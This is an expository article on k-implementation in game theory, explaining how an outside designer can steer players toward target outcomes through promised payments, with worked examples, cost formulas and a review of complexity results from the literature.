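# The cost of paying players to change their behaviour: promises, realised payments and budgets

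## Games, dominated strategies and a designer who can only promise money

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A *game* consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. On their own, the players may reach an outcome that suits none of them, or one that an interested third person dislikes. Suppose this third person has money but cannot control the players' choices or change the rules of the game. How much would it cost to bring the players to a particular outcome?

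The outsider is the *designer*, and the outcome, or set of outcomes, that the designer wants is the *target*. Reaching the target can cost much less than the sums on offer, and in some games it costs nothing, because an offer can change what players do even if the designer never has to pay it.

### A game as a table

Monderer and Tennenholtz's *K-Implementation*, presented at a conference in 2003 and published in a journal in 2004, uses a small game about congestion. Two players each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, such as a machine or a communication line. A player alone on the fast provider gets a payoff of 6, and a player alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, and so does each player's payoff. The payoffs are amounts of money, and the table lists Player 1's first in each cell.

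| | Player 2 picks Fast | Player 2 picks Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Player 1 picks Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

A *strategy* is one of the choices open to a player, here Fast or Slow. An *outcome* consists of one strategy for each player and corresponds to one cell of the table.

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The top right cell is one, because Player 1 would drop from 6 to 2 by switching and Player 2 from 4 to 3. The bottom left cell is another, with the roles swapped. The other two cells are not equilibria, because a player who shares a provider gains by leaving it. Each player prefers the equilibrium that gives him the fast provider, and they cannot tell from the table which to expect, so they may well choose the same provider.

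One strategy *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. The other strategy is then a *dominated strategy*. A strategy that dominates all of a player's other strategies is a *dominant strategy*. In the table above, neither choice dominates the other, because Fast is better if the other player picks Slow (6 against 2) and Slow is better if the other player picks Fast (4 against 3).

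If the slow provider is worse, paying 2 to a lone user and 1 to each of two users, Fast pays 3 against 2 when the other player picks Fast, and 6 against 1 when the other picks Slow. Fast is therefore dominant for both players, and neither has to predict what the other will do. Both pick Fast and get 3 each, although they would have had 8 between them by splitting up.

### Rules that somebody else has written

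Economists have a well-developed theory, called mechanism design, of how to get good outcomes from self-interested people. The theorist starts from the result that a government or a seller wants and looks for a game whose rules will produce it. A seller who designs an auction, for example, decides what counts as a bid, who wins and what the winner pays. If bidders have a reason to understate what the goods are worth to them, the seller can change the payment rule to remove that reason.

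All of this assumes that the person with the goal also writes the rules, which is often not the case. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of a network manager who wants the users of a distributed system to behave differently but cannot simply replace the communication protocols. Another of their examples is a broker with an interest in the outcome of an auction run by an agency that sells to the public on its own terms. In both cases the game already exists, and people will play it whether or not the outsider intervenes.

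Monderer and Tennenholtz place their approach between mechanism design and the long tradition of studying how people behave in existing games. Their designer takes the game as given and adds promises of money to it.

### What the designer can do and what the players will do

The designer's only power in this model is to make promises of payment that players trust. When the designer promises a player a sum for a certain outcome, the player counts on that sum exactly as he counts on the payoffs in the table. Whether a real promisor could earn that much trust depends on its reserves.

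The designer also sees what every player did. In the congestion game, the designer knows who connected to which provider, so a promise can refer to any cell of the table. A designer who sees less has to base payments on less detailed information, which changes how much the designer pays.

The designer may pay players but never fine them. A fine could discourage a strategy by lowering its payoff, but without fines the designer must instead raise the payoff of another strategy above it. The designer also cannot remove strategies, so a player willing to forgo the money can still do whatever he could do before.

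Monderer and Tennenholtz put all payoffs in a common monetary unit and add the promised sum to them. A player with 3 from the game and 10 from the designer has 13. The model assumes that no player resents the offer or values a paid 10 differently from an earned one. It has a single designer, who in the basic version knows the whole payoff table. Monderer and Tennenholtz list rival designers and players who collude to collect on the promises among their open problems.

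The model assumes only that no player uses a dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Players need not expect an equilibrium, form beliefs about one another, or think one another rational. The model assumes no more because the case for expecting equilibrium play is contested, above all when a game has several equilibria. Dybvig (2025), who shared a Nobel prize for a model of bank runs with one good and one bad equilibrium, similarly finds it unclear how people would know which equilibrium everybody else has in mind. Players need no such knowledge to avoid a dominated strategy.

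The assumption that players avoid dominated strategies can be disputed, since real people sometimes pick them. But almost any other theory of play would require the designer to assume more.

### Promises, payments and exposure

A *promise schedule* V sets how much the designer will pay each player in each possible outcome. If player i gets Uᵢ(x) from the game itself in outcome x, and the designer promises a further Vᵢ(x) ≥ 0, the player's total payoff is Uᵢ(x) + Vᵢ(x).

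Suppose the designer wants the two players of the congestion game to use different providers. Monderer and Tennenholtz propose promising Player 1 a payment of 10 if both pick Fast, and Player 2 a payment of 10 if both pick Slow.

| | Player 2 picks Fast | Player 2 picks Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Player 1 picks Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now dominant for Player 1, who gets 13 rather than 4 or 6 rather than 2, depending on what Player 2 does. Slow is dominant for Player 2, who gets 4 rather than 3 or 12 rather than 6. The players therefore choose different actions and end up in the top right cell. The designer promised nothing for that cell, so every promise is kept without any payment.

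The general definition asks for the same thing in any game. Add V to the payoffs and strike out every dominated strategy. V is an *implementation* of the target set O if each player has at least one strategy left and every combination of the remaining strategies lies in O. (The condition that something must be left matters only in infinite games. If a player may name any number below 1 and receives the number he names, a larger one always exists, and all his strategies are dominated.)

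The *realised payment* is the money the designer hands over in the outcome that occurs. Several outcomes may remain after dominated strategies are removed, and the designer cannot know in advance which will occur, so Monderer and Tennenholtz judge a payment schedule by the largest total it requires in any remaining outcome. If that total is at most k, they call the schedule a k-implementation. The *implementation cost* of the target O, written k(O), is the smallest worst-case total of any schedule that implements O.

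The cost k(O) is a greatest lower bound, so the designer may not be able to achieve it exactly. Suppose a single player earns 5 from one option and 3 from another, and the designer wants her to choose the option worth 3. A promise of 2 only makes the two options equally good for her, so neither is dominated. Any promise above 2 works, so the cost is 2 even though no schedule achieves exactly 2. With more than one player, the designer can often avoid paying the extra amount by breaking the tie in an outcome that will not occur.

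*Exposure* is the most the designer would owe in any outcome, including outcomes the schedule gives players reason to avoid. The designer would need this much in reserve to be sure of keeping every promise. In the congestion example the exposure is 10, because the two promises belong to different cells and the designer can never owe both.

Realised payment and exposure can differ because a promise for one outcome affects how a player ranks his strategies even when play ends in another. Realised payment includes only what is promised for the outcome the players reach, while exposure includes the promises for every outcome.

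The promises of 10 are larger than necessary. If both players choose Fast, player 1 gets 3 but could get 4 by switching to Slow, so a promise of 1 is enough to produce a tie. Player 1 already does better with Fast if player 2 chooses Slow. Player 2 needs a promise of 4 in the Slow–Slow cell to raise the payoff there from 2 to 6. These smaller promises reduce the exposure from 10 to 4, and the realised payment stays at zero.

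The designer needs a budget of 4 to back the promises only because the model assumes so little about how the players reason. Once Player 1 has his promise, he has no reason to pick Slow. If Player 2 worked this out, he would expect Player 1 to pick the fast provider and would choose Slow without being promised anything, because that gives him 4 instead of 3. A designer who could count on this reasoning would need only to promise 1 to Player 1. Monderer and Tennenholtz do not let the designer count on it. Player 2 may have no idea what Player 1 will do, so the designer has to insure him against Player 1 picking Slow. Player 1 never does, so in this game the weaker assumption adds nothing to what the designer spends, but it raises the budget needed from 1 to 4.

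### Insurance that nobody claims

The trick predates Monderer and Tennenholtz, who cite three earlier works with similar examples. The oldest, Dybvig and Spatt's *Adoption externalities as public goods* (1983), studies things that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as telephones or a standard unit of measurement. You want a telephone if everyone else has one, but not if nobody does, because you would have no one to call. Everyone having a telephone and nobody having one are therefore both equilibria, and everybody prefers the first.

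A government can encourage adoption by guaranteeing a minimum number of adopters. In a made-up example, ten people can each buy a telephone for 5, and it is worth 1 to its owner for every other person who has one. If all ten buy, each gains 4, while a lone buyer loses 5. The government promises that if too few people buy, it will top up each buyer's result to a gain of 1. Buying then yields at least 1 whatever the others do, and not buying yields 0, so everyone buys and the government owes nothing. The most it could have owed is 12 in total, if only three or four people had bought.

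Dybvig compares the guarantee with deposit insurance, which keeps depositors from running on a bank and also costs nothing in equilibrium. In a 1974 model, Jeffrey Rohlfs had instead suggested a discount for early adopters, which has to be paid even when adoption succeeds.

Park (2003) sets out the limits of the guarantee in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*. The government must know the distribution of people's preferences, because otherwise it cannot tell a shortfall from the highest adoption this population could have reached. The free scheme also raises adoption only to the level that people would sustain on their own once they expected it. That level is still too low for society, since buyers ignore the benefit they give other owners. Dybvig and Spatt proposed a second scheme to close the remaining gap, but it costs money.

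A footnote in Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) uses the same device. The paper studies a party who makes offers to many people at once when each person's deal affects the others, as when a corporate raider bids for a company's shares. The raider may do best with an offer that lapses unless every shareholder accepts. But a shareholder who expects someone else to refuse then has no reason to accept, so universal refusal can also be an equilibrium. Segal's solution is to promise those who accept a large enough payment if others refuse. This makes accepting weakly dominant, and slightly higher payments when everyone accepts make it strictly dominant. Segal's principal writes the contracts and can also collect money under them, so the footnote is closer to mechanism design than to the case of a designer who can only pay.

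The remaining citation, Spiegler's *Extracting interaction-created surplus* (2000), studies the gains that intermediaries such as matchmakers can draw from dealings between two other parties. Each of these earlier authors studied a particular kind of market, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz set out to calculate k(O) for an arbitrary game and an arbitrary target.

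## The price of one target outcome

Monderer and Tennenholtz give the exact cost of bringing about one particular outcome, written z. In the congestion game, getting the two players to use different providers costs nothing, but getting both to use the same provider, fast or slow, costs money.

### Adding up the temptations

To find the cost of z, take the players one at a time. Hold everyone else to their part in z and work out how much more this player could get by doing something different. The implementation cost is the sum of these gains:

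k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [ Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ]

Here zᵢ is player i's strategy in z, z₋ᵢ denotes the other players' strategies, and the maximum is over all of player i's strategies xᵢ. No player's term is negative, because xᵢ = zᵢ gives a difference of zero. The formula holds for finite games in which every player has at least two strategies.

In the congestion game, two players who share the fast provider get 3 each, and either could get 4 by leaving. Each would gain 1, so the outcome costs 2. Two players who share the slow provider get 2 each, and either could get 6 by leaving, so that outcome costs 8. The two outcomes in which the players use different providers are equilibria, so neither player gains by moving and the cost is zero.

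| Target (Player 1, Player 2) | Player 1's best gain | Player 2's best gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, Fast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, Fast | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow, Slow | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which self-interest leads everybody to a bad result. Each of two players can cooperate or defect, with payoffs such as these:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
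|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is dominant, so both players defect and get 1 each. If both cooperate, each gets 3 but could get 5 by defecting, so making both cooperate costs 2 per player, or 4 in total. The designer can do this by promising 2 to anyone who cooperates, whatever the other player does. Cooperating then gives the same payoff as defecting, 5, if the other player cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if he defects. An outcome in which only one player cooperates costs 1, because the cooperator gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, while the defector already gets his best payoff.

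Each player gets 3 when both cooperate and would have got 1 without the designer, so neither needs compensation for the change. The designer still has to pay them, because each could get 5 by defecting while the other cooperates. The formula does not depend on what the players would have done without the promises.

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, also write the cost as the sum of the players' best-response payoffs minus their total payoff at z. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff against the others' strategies. For mutual cooperation, the cost is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4. After the payment, each player gets exactly as much as his best deviation would have given him.

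### Why no schedule costs less

The designer wants zᵢ to be the only strategy of player i that survives once the promises are in place. In a finite game, zᵢ must then dominate all the player's other strategies. Each of the others is dominated by some strategy, and if that strategy does not survive either, a third one dominates them both. This chain never returns to an earlier strategy, so in a finite game it must end at a strategy that nothing dominates, which can only be zᵢ. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) give the full argument in *Game Implementation*, while Monderer and Tennenholtz simply use the result.

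A promise to pay player i for playing any strategy other than zᵢ raises that strategy's payoff, so the designer can cancel all such promises and zᵢ will still dominate. The designer therefore needs to promise him payments only for the cells in which he plays zᵢ.

Suppose the other players all play their part in z. Player i must do at least as well with zᵢ as with any alternative, so the promise Vᵢ(z) must be at least his best gain from deviating. The designer will actually have to pay this promise, because z is the outcome that occurs. Summing over the players shows that every schedule costs at least the amount given by the formula.

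The following schedule costs no more than this. The designer promises each player exactly his best gain from deviating at z, to be paid if everyone plays z. For the cells in which he plays zᵢ but somebody else departs from z, the designer promises him enough to make zᵢ strictly better than his other actions there. Playing zᵢ is then dominant, because it is at least as good as any alternative when the others follow z and strictly better when they don't. Nobody departs from z, so the designer never pays the promises in the other cells.

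The schedule printed in *K-Implementation* mistakenly sets the promise in every cell from the gain at z, plus an arbitrary extra amount, when it should use the gain available in that cell. For the target (Fast, Slow), the printed version would allow a promise to Player 1 of only 0.5 if both pick Fast. He would then get 3.5 from Fast and 4 from Slow, so Fast would not be dominant. The error affects only promises that the designer never pays, and the formula is correct.

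The proof also shows that the designer can work out the cost from a few exact payoffs. Ten players with five strategies each have 9,765,625 possible outcomes, but the cost of any one depends on the payoffs in only 41 cells, which are the target itself and the four deviations open to each player. For all other cells, an upper limit on the payoffs is enough, because the designer only has to set the unpaid promises high enough.

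Making the target strategies dominant costs no more than making the target a Nash equilibrium. Even for an equilibrium, each player's promise at z must cover his largest gain from deviating, so the total is the same. Kolumbus and colleagues explain that the further promises needed for dominance apply only to outcomes that do not occur.

### Equilibria are free

No term in the formula is negative, so the cost is zero only if every term is zero, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. An outcome can therefore be implemented at zero cost exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

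A designer who is unwilling to pay anything can reach only outcomes that were already equilibria, however large the promises. For example, no schedule of promises brings about mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for free, because a player who expects the other to cooperate will defect unless promised a payment for the case where both cooperate.

The designer can, however, choose any equilibrium and pay nothing, and does not need to predict which one the players would have reached on their own. In the congestion game, the fast provider is worth 2 more than the slow one, but the designer can give it to either player and pay nothing.

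Paying players to reach a bad equilibrium costs no more than paying them to reach a good one. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) give an example in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, in which two bank robbers can each stay silent, testify against the other or confess. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both testify, they serve three. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves four years. If either confesses, both serve four years.

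Two robbers can each stay silent, testify or confess, and the first two strategies dominate confessing. But once one robber has confessed, his partner gets the same sentence whatever he does, so two confessions are a Nash equilibrium. The police commander makes each robber two promises if he confesses. If his partner testifies, he gets two years off his sentence. If his partner stays silent, he goes free and gets a share of the loot worth another year. Confessing now dominates the other strategies. Both men confess, so neither promise applies, and each serves four years instead of the three he would have served if both had testified.

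The telephone network from Dybvig and Spatt's work can fail in the same way. Nobody owning a telephone is also an equilibrium, so a rival supplier could stop the network from forming at no cost. In the example with ten people, the rival promises to pay everyone who declines a telephone whatever he would have gained by buying one. That gain is 4 if all nine others buy and nothing if five or fewer do. Buying is then never better than declining, and it is worse when few others buy, so nobody buys and the rival owes nothing.

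Monderer and Tennenholtz extend the result to equilibria in which players choose at random, and treat it as evidence that Nash equilibrium matters as a normative idea as well as a prediction. They have a point, since an outsider with only a reputation for keeping promises can establish any equilibrium but no other outcome. But the outcomes in the robbers and missing telephone network examples are also equilibria, so an outcome can be free to establish without being desirable.

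A regulator that knows which outcome it wants can use the formula to avoid predicting equilibria. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) applies it to a city that regulates a fleet of self-driving taxis and a public transit operator. Earlier models search over taxes and subsidies and predict the equilibrium between the operators under each policy. When a policy has several equilibria, its evaluation depends on which one the modeller assumes.

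Li and colleagues start instead from the operating plan the city wants. They calculate how much the taxi company could gain by changing its prices and routes while transit keeps to the plan, and how much the transit operator could gain by changing its frequencies while the taxis keep to it. The payment is the sum of these two gains. In their Manhattan case study, the main source of the conflict between private and public interest changed with the level of congestion.

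Calculating each gain means solving a large optimisation problem, which the city can rarely do exactly. Overestimating what an operator could earn by deviating only adds to the city's expense, but if the city underestimates it, the payment is too small and the operator deviates. Li and colleagues therefore look for guaranteed upper bounds on the operators' best profits, so that the city pays somewhat more than the true cost but can be sure the payment is enough.

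### Ties

At the minimum payment, a player can be exactly indifferent between two choices. Suppose the designer wants both players on the fast provider and promises each of them 1 if both pick it. If the second player picks Fast, the first gets 3 + 1 = 4 from Fast and 4 from Slow. Fast dominates Slow only because it brings 6 against 2 when the second player picks Slow. A player who is certain that the other will pick Fast therefore has no reason to prefer it to Slow.

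The two split outcomes are still Nash equilibria of the game with payments. The player on the slow provider gets 4 whether he stays or moves, so he has no reason to move. The minimum payment therefore works only if players avoid a dominated strategy even when they expect to lose nothing by playing it. This is a stronger assumption than it first appears, and a cautious designer would break the tie by promising each player 1.01, for a total of 2.02. Any total above 2 would do.

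Under strict dominance, a strategy must do better than the alternatives in every case, with no ties. Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016) note in a footnote to *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* that the cost is the same under ordinary and strict dominance, since an arbitrarily small addition to the promises makes ordinary dominance strict. This is one reason to define the cost as a greatest lower bound.

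The choice does affect whether exactly k(z) is enough. Under ordinary dominance, the designer can reach the bound by breaking ties in a cell that never occurs. This requires at least two players, a condition Li and colleagues state, because a lone player has no opponent whose choices could create an unpaid cell.

Under strict dominance, the designer can reach the bound only if every player would lose by deviating from z. Splitting up in the congestion game meets this condition and is free under either definition. Both robbers confessing does not meet it, because a robber whose partner confesses gets the same sentence whatever he does. The commander would therefore have to take at least a few minutes off each sentence.

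### Games with infinitely many strategies

With infinitely many strategies, the formula can fail. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which Player 1 can choose z₁ or name any number strictly between 0 and 1. If he names a number, he receives that amount. If he chooses z₁, he receives 0.5 when Player 2 plays z₂ and 10 when she plays her other strategy, x₂. They do not specify her payoffs, so suppose that z₂ is dominant for her.

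A larger number dominates any number Player 1 names. Nothing dominates z₁, because no number gives him as much as the 10 he can get from z₁. So z₁ is his only undominated strategy, and by the definition (z₁, z₂) has a zero-cost implementation in which the designer promises nothing. Yet (z₁, z₂) is not a Nash equilibrium, because Player 1 gets 0.5 there and could get 0.9 or 0.99 by naming a number.

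It would be rash to expect a real person to choose z₁ in this game, and the zero cost is an artefact of letting Player 1 choose from a continuum. If Player 1 has to name a whole number of cents, the game is finite, 0.99 dominates every other number, and the formula gives a cost of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. With tenths of a cent the cost is 0.499. It approaches 0.5 as the steps get finer, and is zero only when the choices are continuous.

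The proof follows a chain of dominating strategies, and it fails here because the chain never ends. Economists already knew this kind of problem from mechanism design, where the designer writes the rules. Jackson (1992) showed that, under a basic condition on preferences, a designer who can use any rules can implement any social goal in undominated strategies. The result depends on rules that reward whoever announces the highest integer. Since there is no highest integer, every announcement is worse than some other. Without such rules, a goal that picks a single outcome for each set of preferences can be implemented only if it is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody ever gains by misstating their preferences.

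Monderer and Tennenholtz exclude these cases by requiring the game to be *regular*, which means that each player's set of strategies is compact and payoffs vary continuously with the strategies. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points. A continuous payoff on a compact set always has a maximum, so the best deviation in the formula exists, and every dominated strategy is dominated by an undominated one. If Player 1 may name any number from 0 to 1 inclusive, naming 1 is undominated, and (z₁, z₂) costs 0.5, which matches the formula.

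The promises must also be continuous, a condition Monderer and Tennenholtz do not mention; they omit the proof for regular games. Otherwise the designer could recreate the problem by promising Player 1 an extra 1 for naming any number below 1 and nothing for naming 1. Naming a number x below 1 would then earn 1 + x, and a slightly larger number would earn more, while naming 1 would earn only 1. Every number would again be dominated, z₁ would survive because of the 10, and the designer would get (z₁, z₂) without paying anything.

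Some applications do not satisfy compactness. A taxi company, for example, can set any price, so its strategy set has no upper limit. Li and colleagues replace compactness with a weaker condition, that every player has a best response with a finite payoff whatever the others do. The formula then holds if promises must make each target strategy dominant outright, so that an endless chain of dominated strategies is not enough. The taxi company in their model always has such a best response. As its fare on a route rises, passengers switch to transit so quickly that revenue falls towards zero. If it pays people to ride, its losses grow without limit as the payment increases. The best fare therefore lies between these extremes.

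## Accepting any of several outcomes, and how hard the cheapest promises are to find

A designer may not care which of several outcomes occurs. For example, a network manager may want the two players of the congestion game on different providers without minding who gets the fast one. The definition of k(O) allows for this because the target O can contain any number of outcomes.

A designer who accepts any of several outcomes can apply the single-outcome formula to each one and choose the cheapest. This is quick, but it can cost much more than necessary. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game in which each of four acceptable outcomes costs 11 on its own, while a designer who accepts any of the four pays only 2.

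### How four outcomes can cost less than one

A variant of matching pennies has the same two costs. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 7 if the coins match, and Player 2 gets 7 if they differ. Instead of showing a coin, a player may bet on the other's coin, and a correct bet pays 9. If both players bet, there is no coin to bet on and both get nothing.

| | Heads | Tails | Bet on heads | Bet on tails |
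|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 7, 0 | 0, 7 | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 7 | 7, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 9 |
| **Bet on heads** | 9, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bet on tails** | 0, 0 | 9, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The designer wants both players to show a coin, so the target is the four cells in the top left. Suppose first that the designer accepts only (Heads, Heads). Player 1 gets 7 there and could get 9 by betting on heads. Player 2 gets 0 and could also get 9, so the outcome costs 2 + 9 = 11. Each of the other three target cells also costs 11, because the winner could gain 2 by switching and the loser could gain 9.

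To get any of the four outcomes, the designer promises 2 to whoever wins with a coin, and 1 to anyone who shows a coin while the other player bets. Heads now gives Player 1 9 against heads, 0 against tails and 1 against a bet. Betting on heads gives him 9, 0 and 0 in the same cases, so Heads dominates it. Likewise, Tails dominates betting on tails. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so for her Tails dominates betting on heads, and Heads dominates betting on tails. Neither player bets, and the designer pays 2 whichever sides they show.

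No schedule does better. A bet on any side Player 2 might still show would earn Player 1 a payoff of 9, and no coin earns him more than 7. The designer therefore has to add at least 2 in some cell that can occur.

For a single target outcome, each player must have one strategy that dominates all his others. For a set of outcomes, a desired strategy must still dominate each undesired one, but different desired strategies can dominate different undesired ones. Heads dominates one of Player 1's bets and Tails dominates the other. The player whose coin loses gets nothing from the designer, even though he would have done better to bet, because the designer only needs his choice to have been undominated when he made it.

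If a correct bet paid 99 and a winning coin 97, each single outcome would cost 101 and the set would still cost 2. Eidenbenz and colleagues point out that the gap in their example has no upper limit.

### Exact implementation and average cost

An implementation can rule out some of the target outcomes. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Player 1 has three strategies and Player 2 has two.

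| | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **s₂** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **s₃** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The designer wants Player 1 to choose s₁ or s₃ and Player 2 to choose t₁. A promise of 1 to Player 1 in the cell (s₁, t₁) makes s₁ worth 2 or 1, depending on Player 2's choice, so it dominates s₂, which is worth 2 or 0. Player 2 gets the same payoff from both her strategies in every row, so any small promise to her in the t₁ column makes t₁ dominate t₂. If the designer promises her 0.1 in (s₁, t₁), the total cost is 1.1. Promising it in (s₂, t₁) instead also makes t₁ dominate t₂, but the cost is only 1 because Player 1 never chooses s₂.

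s₁ also dominates s₃, so only one of the two acceptable outcomes is left. An *exact implementation* leaves all the target strategies undominated, and no others. The designer can make the schedule exact by promising Player 1 a further 1 if he plays s₃ and Player 2 plays t₂. If Player 2 plays t₂, s₃ is then worth 2 and s₁ is worth 1. Otherwise s₃ is worth 0 and s₁ is worth 2, so neither dominates the other. Player 2 never plays t₂, so the extra promise costs nothing, and the worst-case cost is still 1.

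Eidenbenz and colleagues also study an *average cost*, which treats every remaining outcome as equally likely. It is meant for players who know only their own payoffs and pick at random among their undominated strategies. The exact schedule leaves two outcomes possible, (s₁, t₁) and (s₃, t₁), which cost the designer 1 and 0. Its average cost is therefore 0.5, which is cheaper than the other schedule, which always costs 1.

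The saving comes from tempting Player 1 to play s₃, which earns him nothing against t₁. If he works out that Player 2 will certainly play t₁, he will choose s₁ and the designer will pay 1. The worst-case cost does not depend on how players choose among their remaining strategies, so it is the safer guide for a designer who must fund the payments.

A set of outcomes can have an exact implementation only if it consists of every combination of some list of strategies for each player. Such sets are called *rectangular* because in a two-player table they can be arranged as a block. The two split outcomes of the congestion game do not form a rectangular set, because if each player may choose either provider, both may choose the same one. A designer who would accept either split therefore has to settle on one of them.

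In general, the cost of a target is the lowest exact cost of any rectangular set inside it. With two players and ten acceptable strategies each, there are 1,023 ways to choose a non-empty list for each player, and so 1,046,529 pairs of lists. The question is whether there is a quicker way to find the lowest cost than trying every pair.

### Two results that did not hold

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, here the payoff table. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which one can check a proposed solution fast, such as whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP. Most researchers doubt that any NP-hard problem has a fast method. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard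 is a *reduction*, which turns each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer.

Monderer and Tennenholtz gave incorrect arguments that finding the cost of a set of outcomes is NP-hard and that finding the cost of an exact implementation is fast.

The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a two-player game. Each variable gives both players one strategy for "true" and one for "false", and each clause gives them one more. The game is meant to let the designer implement the target at a cost of 2 only if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula.

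The formula for single outcomes is enough to show the mistake. Suppose both players choose "true" for the same variable, which the target allows. Player 1 gets 2 and could get at most 3 by switching. Player 2 gets 101 and could get at most 100 by switching. This outcome therefore costs 1, whether or not the logical formula has a solution. Player 1 gets 50 if both players choose the same clause, and the proof wrongly treats this payoff as an obstacle to the designer. The designer can make sure that Player 2 never chooses a clause, and can then match the 50 with a promise that nobody collects.

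The supposedly fast method for exact implementation starts with large promised payments to each player for playing his target strategies when the other player plays a strategy outside the target. It then adds the same promised payment to Player 1 in every target cell and raises it step by step until his target strategies dominate all his others. Then it does the same for Player 2.

Raising every cell equally wastes money. In the coin game, the method stops at promising each player 2 in all four target cells, a total of 4, although the designer needs to pay only the winner. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a counterexample in which the method reaches a cost of 5 when 3 is enough.

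Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues already reported in *Manipulation in Games* (2007) that the complexity results were incorrect. Repairing them took much longer, and in 2011 the same group could only conjecture that the problem was NP-hard in both its exact and its general form.

### Choosing what dominates what

The 2011 paper did prove a result about the average cost, and the proof shows most clearly where the difficulty comes from. It starts from the *set cover* problem, which is to find the fewest sets in a given collection that together include every item on a list. The paper's example has five items and four sets: {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3}.

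Player 1 has an undesired strategy for each item and a desired strategy for each set. Player 2 can name an item or play another strategy, d. If she names an item, Player 1 earns 5 by choosing that item or any set that contains it, and nothing otherwise. If she plays d, he earns 1 by choosing an item and nothing by choosing a set.

A set strategy can therefore dominate all the items it contains for a single promise of 1, paid if Player 2 plays d. To make it dominate an item outside the set, the designer would have to promise 5 in another cell that can occur. The cheapest plan is therefore to pick the smallest group of sets that covers all the items and promise 1 for each set. Here {1, 4} and {2, 3, 5} are enough. Two of the target's 24 outcomes carry a payment of 1, so the average cost is 1/12.

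Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, and no fast method can guarantee a cover within a fixed multiple of the smallest size unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Eidenbenz and colleagues show that the same holds for average cost, and that the guaranteed multiple must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of undesired strategies. Their theorem also multiplies this bound by the number of players, but the proof does not support that factor. If the designer overpays every player by the same proportion, the total is too high by that proportion.

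The argument does not carry over to worst-case cost. A designer who promised 1 for each of the four sets would still pay at most 1 in any outcome, so they would not need to find the smallest cover.

Deng and colleagues published the first correct hardness proofs for the worst case in 2016. One proof needs six players, and the other needs only two but uses a broader notion of dominance, under which a random mixture of strategies can also dominate. Suppose three strategies earn (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) against the other player's two strategies, and the designer wants to remove the third. If a single strategy has to dominate it, the designer must add 1.5 to one of the zeros. If mixtures count, adding 0.5 to every payoff of the first two strategies is enough, because an even mixture of (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5) earns 1.5 in both cases.

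In 2022, Chen and colleagues proved, without needing mixtures, that the problem is NP-hard with two players, ordinary dominance and a budget of zero. With a zero budget, the designer has no amounts to fine-tune, because promises must be zero for outcomes that can occur and can be as large as the designer likes for the others.

Their reduction uses a stricter covering problem, in which each set has three items and each item appears in three sets. The chosen sets must include every item exactly once. Each player has an undesired strategy for each item and a desired strategy for each way of covering an item, such as "cover item 7 with set B". Three rules in the payoffs force the designer to find such a cover.

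- Player 1 earns 2 from the plain strategy "item 7" whenever Player 2 covers item 7, whichever set she uses. From "cover item 7 with set B" he earns 2 only if she also uses B. To make the second strategy dominate the first without paying, the designer must rule out Player 2's other two ways of covering item 7. Each item then has at most one set.
- "Item 7" also earns Player 1 a payoff of 1 when Player 2 covers some other item with a set that contains item 7. He can match this for free only by covering item 7 with that same set. So if the designer uses a set for one of its items, it has to serve for all three.
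- Player 2 earns 1 by covering the item that follows Player 1's on the list. If any item is covered, the next one must be too, and so on round the whole list.

The designer can reach the target at zero cost exactly when a perfect cover exists. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is choosing which desired strategy should dominate each undesired one.

They also proved that the exact case is NP-hard for two players, by a reduction from map colouring. Each vertex of a map-like network becomes an undesired strategy, and the designer must choose which of three coloured versions of the vertex will dominate it. If two neighbours get the same colour, the designer must pay both players at once and exceeds the budget.

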